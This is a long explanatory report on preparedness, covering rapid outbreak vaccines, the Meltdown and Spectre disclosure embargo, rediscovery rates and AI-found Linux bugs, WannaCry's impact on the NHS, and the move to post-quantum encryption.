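| Outbreak | Vaccine available at the start | First doses for people at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan virus, Uganda, 2022 | Candidate available, but no trial under way | None before the outbreak ended |
| Marburg virus, Rwanda, 2024 | Candidate already through Phase 1 | Doses arrived within 9 days of the declaration |
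| Sudan virus, Uganda, 2025 | Same candidate as in 2022 | The week after the first patient died |
| Bundibugyo virus, Congo, 2026 | Early designs only; Ervebo licensed for a related virus | Ervebo in the trial on day 159, Oxford's vaccine on day 197 |

During Rwanda's Marburg outbreak, the Sabin Vaccine Institute, a non-profit developer, supplied vaccine doses for more than 1,700 people, mostly health workers, according to St Vincent Times' *Sabin Vaccine Institute Begins Marburg Vaccine Trial in U.S*. The outbreak killed 23 percent of patients, against a historical average of about 50 percent, but better detection and care could account for the difference. Uganda's 2022 Ebola outbreak ended before a trial could start, although the country had access to a candidate vaccine, according to Graphic Online's *Uganda begins Ebola vaccine trial after new outbreak*. Small outbreaks rarely last long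 enough for a trial to prove that a vaccine works, so a government may have to decide whether to use one in the next outbreak without that proof.

Manufacturers can also make unlicensed doses in advance. During a 2025 outbreak of Rift Valley fever, a livestock disease that also infects people, the Serum Institute took 16 days to produce doses of a ChAdOx1 vaccine. In January 2026 CEPI, Oxford and the institute announced what CEPI called the largest reserve yet of experimental vaccine for the disease. A reserve saves the manufacturing time and lets a trial begin as soon as an outbreak does, if the trial's protocol and approvals are ready. Like the smallpox stockpile, though, such a reserve covers only one disease.

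### Whether the evidence on safety would be enough

Authorising a vaccine within 100 days means giving it to people before anyone has watched many recipients for long. If none of the *n* people vaccinated in a trial has a particular reaction, the reaction could still affect up to about 3 in every *n* people. Oxford's first Bundibugyo trial enrolled 50 adults, so it could have missed a reaction that affects one person in twenty. A trial would need to vaccinate about 5,700 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of the heart inflammation caused by smallpox vaccine, which affects one in 1,900 recipients.

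Developers reply that a platform brings its own safety record. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate receives CEPI backing* (2026) cites "extensive safety data" on all the platforms involved. That reply is reasonable for reactions caused by the platform, which should be similar across vaccines, but it does not cover reactions to the new component, including the possibility that a vaccine makes the disease worse. A platform's record can also include serious harms. In 2021 European regulators linked the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine to rare and sometimes fatal blood clots, after millions of people had received it.

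The acceptable risk from a vaccine depends on who gets it. The contact of an Ebola patient, exposed to a virus that has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, could sensibly accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious harm, but a healthy young adult in a mild pandemic could not. CEPI's plan therefore starts with those at highest risk, and CEPI wrote in 2022 that nobody should use the plan until research had removed its most serious risks. *100-Day Mission for Future Pandemic Vaccines* (Hernandez-Ruiz, Lopatynsky-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) adds that countries need good monitoring of recipients after the roll-out. Many poor countries would have to build such monitoring systems.

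### Who would get the first doses

By the end of 2021, more than 40 countries had vaccinated less than a fifth of their people against COVID-19. COVAX, the international scheme meant to share doses fairly, lacked early funding and ran into export bans. Hernandez-Ruiz and colleagues fear that a faster process would widen such gaps, because vaccine libraries are largely absent from low- and middle-income countries. CEPI also accepts that shorter timelines could widen them.

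An earlier start to vaccination can help poorer countries even if distribution stays unfair. The model of Barnsley and colleagues kept the unequal roll-out of 2021, yet lower-middle-income countries accounted for 4.80 million of the 8.33 million deaths averted, because many of them had vaccinated few people before the severe Delta wave. High-income countries accounted for 1.33 million. The poorest countries gained least, with 0.26 million deaths averted, partly because their populations are small and young.

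For Bundibugyo, CEPI wrote access terms into its funding agreements, and Gavi committed to buy up to 1.5 million doses of Oxford's vaccine if it succeeds. Doctors Without Borders told AP that prices should cover manufacturing costs plus a reasonable profit. These arrangements are a weak test of whether access would be fair in a pandemic, because few rich countries currently want the same doses.

### Who pays between outbreaks

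The mission's independent secretariat published its yearly assessment on 27 January 2026, less than four months before the Bundibugyo emergency. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concludes that the 100-day target "is not yet achievable in many areas". Research spending on vaccines, drugs and tests for pandemic threats fell again in the 2024 financial year, most steeply for drugs. Many candidates were stuck in early development, and developers had dropped several drug programmes when outbreaks subsided or company strategies changed. The secretariat also noted that arrangements for activating a rapid response were largely untested.

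Deeper cuts followed in 2025. The United States closed BARDA's Project NextGen and a group of antiviral research centres, and its aid agency reduced its vaccine commitments. Britain, Germany and France also cut their health and research budgets. The United States had paid for much of the readiness described above, including Moderna's Zika work. BARDA has awarded Sabin about $252 million since 2019 for its Marburg and Sudan vaccines, so one government's decision to cancel a single programme could have left Rwanda without doses in 2024.

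At that contract's price of about $126 million per virus, a vaccine library with one tested candidate for each of 30 families would cost roughly $3.8 billion. This is probably too low, because neither vaccine under the contract has finished its trials and one per family may not be enough. When Bundibugyo spread, its family, which includes Ebola, already had a licensed vaccine and candidates for two other members. Still, $3.8 billion is less than half of ASPR's estimate of what the American stockpile needs for 2025 to 2029.

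Other funders have taken on part of the work. The European Commission, South Korea, Italy and the US State Department support CEPI's Bundibugyo programme, so some American support remains. But the joint response plan by WHO and Africa's public health agency sought $518 million, and donors had paid out $333 million by late August. CEPI warned then that a shortage of money could delay the efficacy trial. The trial was later delayed, but CEPI did not say how much of the delay was due to the shortage.

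Jimmy Rosen, who runs the antiviral developer READDI, said in the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) that preparedness is "a funding problem, not a science problem". The Bundibugyo response partly supports this view, but it also lacked agreements on sharing samples and running trials. Governments adopted a pandemic agreement at WHO in May 2025 but were still negotiating its rules on sharing pathogens when the secretariat published its report. The secretariat's mandate ends in March 2027, and in January it was still looking for a lasting way to monitor progress towards the target after that.

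## The Meltdown and Spectre embargo, 2017 to 2018

Vaccine developers want everyone to have a new virus's genetic sequence as soon as possible, but people who find a flaw in widely used software or hardware usually keep it secret at first, because a description that helps the maker repair the flaw also helps an attacker use it. In June 2017 researchers at Google told Intel and other chip makers about serious flaws in the processors inside most of the world's computers. The companies kept the flaws secret for about seven months while they built fixes. The flaws became public on 3 January 2018, six days before the agreed date.

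### Deadlines for secrets

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, and the two then agree on a date for publishing the patch and the details. If the flaw affects several vendors, they agree to an embargo so that none of them publishes before the others are ready.

A vendor with no deadline can take as long as it likes to fix a flaw, so some finders set one. CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish any flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It still applies the rule, but its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier publication if attackers are already using the flaw, or later publication if the fix requires changing an established standard.

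Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Its *90+30 policy* adds 30 days for users to install the patch if the vendor releases it in time. If a vendor releases a patch on day 60, Project Zero publishes the details on day 90. A vendor can ask for up to 14 extra days to finish a patch, in which case Project Zero publishes on day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days. The 30 days matter because many owners install patches late. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread through computers whose owners had not installed a patch that was two months old.

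These rules are a compromise in an older dispute. Supporters of full disclosure wanted to publish flaws at once, so that users could protect themselves and vendors would have to act. Their opponents wanted to keep flaws secret until there was a patch. When CERT/CC adopted its rule, Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Government Technology that waiting 45 days "just plays into the hands of the bad guys", who did not need that long. He also thought CERT/CC could not satisfy both sides. Elias Levy, who ran the mailing list where CERT/CC announced the rule, attributed it to younger staff who had grown up with full disclosure.

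Vendors have also objected to disclosure deadlines. Project Zero published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products after the companies missed its 90-day deadline, and the resulting controversy led it to introduce a 14-day grace period, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015).

### Seven months of secrecy

A modern processor saves time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces that another program can detect by timing how quickly memory responds. Meltdown and Spectre use those traces to read data that should be out of reach, such as passwords. An attacker first has to run code on the machine, which is easy on a cloud server because it runs programs from many customers side by side.

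Nobody could replace the world's processors in a few months, so the companies had to work around the flaws in software. Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws in June 2017. According to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*, at least some people at Apple, Amazon and Microsoft had also known since June. The usual 90-day disclosure deadline would have expired in September, but Google extended it twice, first to 3 January and then to 9 January, according to Wccftech's *Intel in Hot Water for Hiding Meltdown & Spectre Bugs*.

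Intel (2018) explained in a letter to Congress that it sells components and depends on its customers to get updates to users. Once the fixes were far enough along, it gave computer manufacturers and cloud providers the information they needed to install them, and required them to keep it secret until 9 January.

Preparing the fixes gave the secret away. Linux developers discuss and review changes to their operating system in public, and the main defence against Meltdown was a large change that slowed some computers down. Developers would hardly have accepted the slowdown without a serious reason. SecurityWeek reports that outside experts worked out from the patches that processors had a critical flaw. The news site The Register published the story on 2 January, and Google released the details the next day.

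Intel told Congress that "significant mitigations were already available and in place" by then, but they were incomplete. Intel had to speed up its deployment plans, and four weeks later its engineers were still working around the clock to improve the mitigations. Hardware changes would come later in the year.

The companies lost only six days out of more than six months. But Intel had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January and had not yet done it when the news broke. A leak cuts off the last days of an embargo, so anyone due to be warned in those days gets no advance warning.

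### Who was left out

US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, learned of the flaws from the public announcement on 3 January, as did CERT/CC. Intel's letter lists CERT/CC's guide to coordinated disclosure among the standards the company had followed. Following its usual practice, Google had left the chip makers to decide whether to inform governments.

Digital Trends' *Intel warned Chinese tech firms of security flaws before telling U.S. government* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Intel told some Chinese customers about the flaws early. Those firms might have passed the information to the Chinese government. ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public* makes the delay sound worse than it was by claiming that the bugs had "begun to spread" by January. Design flaws in a processor do not spread, and Intel knew of no attacks that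 used them.

Leaders of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce wrote to seven companies to ask who had proposed the embargo and whether anyone had considered its effect on sectors such as health care and energy. Intel replied that the risk to industrial control systems was probably low, because most of them do not run outsiders' programs. That was a reasonable answer for a power station, but hospitals also have ordinary office computers and servers, which Intel did not discuss in its letter.

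Intel also argued that telling more people would not have produced the fixes any sooner and would have made a leak more likely. Telling more people probably would not have sped up the design of the fixes, but advance notice can speed up installation, as with OpenSSL in 2022. The risk of a leak was real, but the leak that happened came from the developers' own patches, which the companies had to write anyway. Telling CERT/CC, whose job is to handle such secrets, would have added little to that risk, though telling every hospital would have added a great deal.

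### The chance that somebody else finds the flaw

An embargo assumes that attackers will not find the flaw on their own before it ends. According to SecurityWeek, researchers at several universities and companies discovered Meltdown and Spectre independently of Google. Two teams also found Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw of 2014, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years.

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often different people find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, analysed 207 exploits that a private group had built over 14 years for undisclosed flaws. In the median year, other people found and made public 5.7 percent of the flaws in the group's stock.

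In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris instead counted duplicate reports. Of 2,679 flaws reported to the makers of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, 12.7 percent had a second, independent finder. The rate ranged from 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, on only 57 flaws, to 21.9 percent for Android. The first version of the study had put the chance of a second finder within a year at 15 to 20 percent, Naked Security reported. The revised figure was lower partly because many of the Chrome "duplicates" had come from Google's own automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice.

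If the chance of rediscovery in a year is *r* and the risk is constant, the chance over *d* days is 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*d*/365). The table gives this chance for the two standard deadlines and for a 200-day embargo, roughly the length of Meltdown's.

| Estimate | One year | 45 days | 90 days | 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, median year | 5.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Herr and colleagues, all four products | 12.7% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 7.2% |
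| Herr and colleagues, first version | about 17% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 9.7% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android only | 21.9% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 12.7% |

The two studies' results are closer than they look in the table. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before someone else finds and publishes the flaw behind it. If the risk is constant, that is about 13.5 percent a year, close to the main figure from Herr and colleagues. The lower number comes from taking the median of the yearly results and from a stock that included exploits of uncertain status, which the lifespan estimate leaves out.

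The risk is not constant, however, at least for flaws reported to vendors. Herr and colleagues found that a second person had reported 6.9 percent of the Chrome flaws and 13.9 percent of the Android flaws within a month, about two-thirds of the total for a year. Cutting a deadline from 90 days to 45 therefore removes much less than half the risk. Some of this pattern may come from the method, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so late duplicates go uncounted.

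Neither study counts the most important group, attackers who keep the flaws they find secret. Jason Healey of Columbia University told The Intercept (2017) that critics of government stockpiles worry about flaws that other states and criminals find and don't disclose, which never appear in public records. Any attackers who had found Meltdown in 2016 would have been missing from both data sets. The percentages are therefore better evidence of how easily two people find the same flaw than of the chance that an attacker has it.

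### What a deadline achieves

The economics of disclosure depend heavily on rediscovery rates. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (Rescorla, 2005) questioned whether looking for flaws was worthwhile. If almost nobody else would have found a flaw, finding it and releasing a patch prevents few attacks, and the patch shows attackers where to look. Andy Ozment replied with data from Microsoft's security bulletins of 2002 to 2004, which gave a rediscovery rate of just under 8 percent, high enough that finding flaws first had some value.

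Vendors have an incentive to fix flaws slowly, because a hurried fix costs money and may break customers' systems, while customers bear most of the losses from an attack. A disclosure deadline gives a vendor a reason to hurry. But once the vendor has missed it, publishing the flaw does its users more harm than waiting a little longer. At a rediscovery rate of 17 percent a year, another 30 days of secrecy adds about a 1.5 percent chance that someone else finds the flaw, whereas publication reveals it to everyone.

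A firm deadline is useful because it leads other vendors to fix flaws sooner. Suppose that ten vendors would each take 150 days to fix a flaw without a deadline. Under a firm 90-day deadline, nine finish on day 90 and the tenth on day 120, 30 days after its flaw becomes public. The deadline cuts the total time that the ten groups of users spend with secret, unfixed flaws from 1,500 days to 900, but one group also spends 30 days with a public, unfixed flaw.

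With these invented figures, the deadline therefore prevents 600 days of secret exposure and adds 30 days of public exposure, so it helps if a public day does less than 20 times the harm of a secret one. If attackers use every flaw they know about, the deadline helps only if they already know more than one in twenty of the secret flaws. The real threshold is higher because publication gives many attackers the flaw at once. Rediscovery rates are too uncertain to show whether the real share is above the threshold.

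Google had good reason to extend the Meltdown deadline, because many companies had to act together and no fix was ready in September. If it extended deadlines often, though, vendors would learn that they could ignore them.

### Earlier warnings and duplicate reports

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of much earlier public notice. About a week after reporting a flaw, it now names the vendor and product and gives the date on which the 90 days expire, but it still withholds the technical details (Willis 2025). The trial aims to close the gap between a vendor's fix and its arrival in all products that contain the vendor's code. Companies that build on the code can prepare for an update, which most firms outside the Meltdown embargo could not do. Attackers also learn where to look, and Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the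 change. Big Sleep, Google's project for finding flaws with AI, joined the trial.

By early 2026 AI tools were also making it more common for different people to find the same flaw. Willy Tarreau, a long-standing Linux developer, said that the private mailing list for security reports had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and was getting five to ten a day by 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most were correct, he said, and every day some described a flaw that somebody else had also found, which had never happened before. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior developer, wrote that the duplicates came from different groups within the few days it took to get a fix accepted (greg k-h, 2026).

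Duplicates that arrive within days imply a far higher rate of rediscovery than the 2017 studies found. If one flaw in ten were found again within five days, and that rate stayed constant, 85 percent would be found again within 90 days. Nobody has published the actual share for Linux, and the rate may fall after the first days, as it did for Chrome. The developers' reports are still good evidence that independent discovery has become more common, because similar tools, which attackers can also use, tend to find the same flaws in the same code.

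Linux changed its rules for reporting flaws in response. In April, Tarreau (2026) proposed in *Documentation* that people reporting flaws should no longer copy in the security team by default. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware. Under the new rules, people report these bugs directly to the developers responsible for the code and treat them as already public. The reason given in the new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, is that several researchers often find such bugs on the same day.

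Torvalds overstates the point, since two researchers finding a flaw does not mean that every attacker has it. But the private list also caused practical problems, because people reporting flaws could not see earlier reports, and the developers spent their time sorting duplicates and telling people about fixes from weeks before.

Other organisations have kept their deadlines for now. Anthropic, an AI company that reports flaws found by its model Claude Mythos Preview, will keep its 90-day deadline until the end of 2026 and apply new timelines to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. It also tries to agree with a program's maintainers on how many reports they can handle, and supplies a draft patch when it can. The security researcher Himanshu Anand argues in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that the 90-day period rests on assumptions that no longer hold,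 including that the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw.

Many Linux flaws need no embargo because the developers often accept a fix within days, although the fix then has to reach users. Fixing Meltdown required work by chip makers, operating-system developers and cloud providers. If Google had published the flaws in June 2017, attackers could have started developing exploits months before a patch was available.

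## WannaCry and the patch that many had not installed

Engineers were still working on the fixes for Meltdown when it became public, but the fix for WannaCry had been out for about two months when the attack came in May 2017. The attack did the most damage to organisations that had not installed the fix. WannaCry was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It encrypted the data on each machine and demanded a ransom for restoring it. On Friday 12 May it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, on how the attack affected the National Health Service (NHS) in England.

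The WannaCry worm spread using EternalBlue, a tool built by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that exploits a flaw in Microsoft's Windows. The NSA used the tool for more than five years, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint from The Washington Post. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted other NSA tools on public websites (Fortune, 2016). After learning that the group also had EternalBlue, the NSA privately warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later, and WannaCry followed a month after that, according to Goodin, in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*.

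### Why the NHS was unprotected

The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. WannaCry locked computers at 34 of them. The other 46 mostly shut down systems as a precaution or lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the total was about 19,000. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

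That evening a security researcher triggered a "kill switch" in the worm, which stopped it locking more machines. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two of the NHS's regions, which NHS England attributed to the worm reaching those regions before the kill switch was triggered. The number of infected trusts is therefore a poor measure of how many were open to attack.

The trusts had received several warnings. In 2014 the government told them to have "robust plans" for moving off Windows XP, an old system that Microsoft was ending support for. In July 2016 two official reviews warned that cyber attacks could cut doctors off from patient records. On 17 March 2017 NHS Digital, the service's IT body, sent trusts an alert asking them to install Microsoft's new patch, and another on 28 April. The first alert came 56 days before the attack and the second came 14 days before it.

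The National Audit Office found several reasons why so many machines were still open:

- Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. Their owners had simply not installed it.
- About 5 percent of NHS computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft issued a patch only after the attack. Some of these were inside medical equipment such as MRI scanners, which only the manufacturer could update. Trusts could have disconnected them from the network, at the price of doing some work by hand.
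- Nobody was checking. The Department of Health had no formal way to find out whether trusts had acted on an alert, and NHS Digital could not order them to. It had inspected 88 trusts that volunteered, and none had passed.

The warnings also competed for attention, because NHS Digital sent out 39 alerts between March and May. It found that the organisations that followed its advice mostly had good security already, while vulnerable ones tended to overestimate their readiness.

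The ICO's *NHS cyber attack* quotes Amyas Morse, head of the audit office, as saying that the NHS could have prevented the attack by "following basic IT security best practice". That is fair for the Windows 7 machines and for most of the others, which a properly configured firewall would have protected from the worm. But the auditors found no clear link between infection and how well a trust was managed. Infected trusts tended to be large, and some large trusts said that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to maintain.

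On 12 May NHS England asked trusts to confirm by midnight that they had installed the patch. By Sunday evening, two days after the widely reported attack, 44 percent of family doctors' practices had the necessary patches, though most practices were closed for the weekend. NHS Digital later built an online portal to check whether trusts had acted on its alerts.

### Whether the NSA should have told Microsoft sooner

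Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for "stockpiling" flaws. He compared the leak to the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen, Fortune (2017) reported. An article in The Conversation argued that if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, users would have had much more time to update.

The NSA had a reason not to tell Microsoft about the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. A former official called the intelligence gathered with the tool "unreal", according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* Some officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to disclose. One worry was that a target could discover the tool and turn it against the United States, leaving the whole Defense Department vulnerable.

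Telling Microsoft about the flaw in about 2012 would probably have prevented most of the damage. The patch would have been years old by 2017, and computers bought since its release would have come with it. Windows XP was still supported in 2012, so its users would have been offered the patch too. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) find that attackers have most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure, according to Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024).

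If the NSA had disclosed the flaw as soon as it found it, it would have lost five years of intelligence, and nobody outside the agency can judge what that was worth. The criminals might also have used a different flaw. But the NSA could keep its advantage only as long as nobody else found the flaw or stole the tool. At the rediscovery rates researchers measured in 2017, the chance of someone else finding a given flaw within five years is between about a quarter and a half, if the risk stays constant.

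The agency also had a later chance to warn Microsoft, during the seven months between the Shadow Brokers' first release and Microsoft's patch. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) argues that the NSA considered disclosure only once it could not stop the leak. If the NSA knew in August 2016 that EternalBlue was among the stolen tools, an immediate warning could have given hospitals several more months to install the patch, but it is not public when the agency found out.

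Goodin adds that NSA officials did not tell the outside world how serious the flaw was. A stronger warning might have persuaded some of the trusts that ignored NHS Digital's alerts to act, but it would also have shown attackers which of Microsoft's patches to study.

### The American process for deciding

The US government already had an internal procedure for these decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Criticism over attacks that used withheld flaws led the White House to publish an updated charter for it on 15 November 2017, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. An agency that learns of a new flaw that is not yet publicly known reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA. A board from agencies including the CIA, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department then decides whether to disclose it. If the board votes to disclose, the government tells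 the product's maker within seven business days "when possible", according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017). The secretariat must also publish a yearly report.

The charter gives priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity, but it lets the government keep a flaw secret for intelligence or military use. One critic objected in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) that the process is "policy not law", so any administration can change it. Senators from both parties had introduced a bill in May 2017 to write the process into law.

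This process probably would not have made the NSA disclose EternalBlue. In 2012 the board would have had to weigh the exploit's known intelligence value against the risk of a theft that had not yet happened. The NSA, which has the most to lose from disclosure, also handles the paperwork as secretariat, though that role does not decide the vote.

### How a patch informs attackers

Disclosing a flaw to the maker also has a drawback, because the patch shows attackers where to look, as Drupal's patch did. The maker can hide the change among others, but that only slows the search.

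A patch protects those who install it, but it can also guide attackers to the flaw, which leaves those who don't install it less safe than before unless attackers already knew about it. The WannaCry attackers did not need the patch as a guide, since the Shadow Brokers had published a working exploit.

Mandiant studied 138 flaws that were disclosed in 2023 and exploited by attackers. Attacks on 97 of them began before a patch existed, and attacks on the other 41 began only afterwards, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum. When the first attack came after the patch, it was most likely to come within a month, and nearly all came within six months, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

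The table shows Mandiant's mean time from patch to first attack, with the middle years from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. The last column, from the security company VulnCheck, shows the share of newly exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day the flaw entered the public catalogue. Its earlier figures are from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), and the latest is from ThreatCluster's *Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities Before CVE Publication in 2026*.

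| Period | Mean time from patch to first attack (Mandiant) | Attacked by publication day (VulnCheck) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | – |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | – |
| 2023 | 5 days | – |
| 2024 | −1 day | 23.6% |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | 29.0% |
| First half of 2026 | – | 23.4% |

Installing a patch promptly can still help when the mean is −7 days. Suppose attackers first use seven flaws 16 days before the patch and three flaws 14 days after it. The mean is −7 days, yet an owner who installs every patch within a week fixes three of the ten flaws before attackers use them. Patching the other seven still protects owners whom attackers have not yet reached.

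VulnCheck's share is much lower than Mandiant's 70 percent for 2023, partly because the two firms count different things. Mandiant measures from the release of the patch, while VulnCheck measures from the flaw's publication and includes any flaw, however old, for which it first saw evidence of attack that year. VulnCheck's newest figure is back at its 2024 level, so on this measure attackers did not get faster in early 2026. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says AI has cut the time to attack "from months to hours". But Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the breach data behind the release end in October 2025, before the surge in AI flaw-finding. Kutscher also writes that Mandiant does not regard AI as the direct cause of 2025's breaches.

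### How many install it

Attackers use only a small share of published flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* reports the first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 percent of the number published in that time. An organisation that treated every flaw as urgent would fix about 70 for each one that attackers use. Most organisations wait for a sign that a flaw matters, such as its addition to CISA's list of known exploited flaws.

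Many organizations are slow to fix flaws even after CISA lists them. The security company Qualys gave Verizon more than a billion records of fixes to flaws on CISA's list, counting each flaw on each system as one instance. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35 percent of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw in 2025, up from 27 percent in 2024. About 9 percent, or 47 million instances, had no prospect of a fix in the near term.

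Organisations closed more instances of these flaws than in any earlier year, and the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days. But the number of instances rose from 296 million to 527 million in a year. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* adds that the median organisation had 16 listed flaws to fix, up from 11. Verizon gives a longer time, 43 days, for fully patching a flaw. The nine days are probably for a typical machine and the 43 days for the last machine in the organisation.

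If owners had installed the WannaCry patch at the 2025 pace, between 9 and 35 percent of machines would still have been vulnerable after 56 days. The real share was probably higher, because CISA lists a flaw once attacks have begun, whereas in March 2017 the exploit was not yet public and owners had only Microsoft's word that the patch mattered. In 2025, Qualys's customers fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws before CISA listed them, but that was only 12.1 percent of the total, down from 16.6 percent.

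Verizon's analysts suggest there may be a limit to how fast patching can go if people have to sort, schedule and approve each patch. Abbasi concludes that organisations should let software install fixes automatically. Qualys sells tools for this, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the rising workload supports it. Automatic installation would have helped the NHS with its Windows 7 computers but not with the MRI scanners.

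The harm from unpatched computers depends on the attacker. WannaCry locked each vulnerable computer separately, so a hospital that had patched nine out of ten would have lost at most about a tenth of them. But one unpatched computer can be enough for an intruder who wants secrets because, as the former official quoted in IBTimes UK said of the Defense Department, "You just have to have a foothold inside the network".

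## Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

NHS trusts had eight weeks between the first alert about Microsoft's patch and the WannaCry attack. Organisations that depend on public-key encryption, which protects most internet traffic, have had far longer to prepare. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break this encryption. Standardised replacements have existed since August 2024, and as far as the public knows, nobody has built such a computer. Defenders could still be late, because switching may take them well over a decade and spies can record messages now and read them once the computer exists.

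### What Shor's algorithm would break

Public-key methods let two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret over an open line. Each owner publishes one key of a pair and keeps the other private. In RSA, one of the oldest such methods, the public key contains a number made by multiplying two large primes. Anyone who could find the primes could work out the private key. At the common 2,048-bit size, the number has 617 digits. The best known attack on an ordinary computer takes about 2<sup>112</sup> operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need about 165 million years.

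Browsers and websites use public keys to agree on a shared secret key, which they then use to encrypt the page with a faster "symmetric" method. Computers also use public keys to check digital signatures, which only the holder of the private key can produce. A phone checks a signature to tell whether an update really comes from its maker.

Shor's algorithm finds a number's prime factors by raising a small number to successive powers and keeping only the remainder after dividing each by the number to be factored. The remainders repeat in a cycle, and the length of the cycle can be used to find the factors. For example, to factor 15 using powers of 2, the remainders are 2, 4, 8 and 1 before they repeat, so the cycle has four steps. Raising 2 to half the cycle length gives 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. With an RSA number, the cycle is far too long for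 an ordinary computer to step through, but a quantum computer can combine all the powers in one quantum state and measure how often the pattern repeats. A variant of the algorithm breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer family of methods with much shorter keys.

Symmetric encryption is in much less danger. Quantum computers could guess symmetric keys faster, but Valsorda (2026) explains in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* that the speedup is too small to threaten the usual 128-bit keys. Defenders therefore have to replace only public-key cryptography, though it is built into nearly everything that connects to a network.

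### Harvest now, decrypt later

An eavesdropper who records an encrypted connection also records the exchange that set up its secret key. With a large enough quantum computer, the eavesdropper could later work out that key and read the conversation. This tactic is called harvest now, decrypt later. *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?* (Caballar, 2026) repeats a report that governments are "data harvesting on a grand scale", but the amount they have stored is not public.

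Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, expressed the problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption and *z* the years until a quantum computer can break it. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some of the data will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

Suppose that records must stay secret for 10 years, replacing the encryption takes 5 years, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 6. A record sent in year 5, just before the replacement is finished, must stay secret until year 15. The quantum computer can read it from year 6, so the record is exposed for 9 years. The table shows the exposure under other assumptions.

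| Data must stay secret (*x*) | Replacement takes (*y*) | Machine arrives in (*z*) | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 years | 6 years | 9 years |
| 10 years | 1 year | 6 years | 5 years |
| 10 years | 5 years | 15 years | none |
| 1 year | 5 years | 6 years | none |

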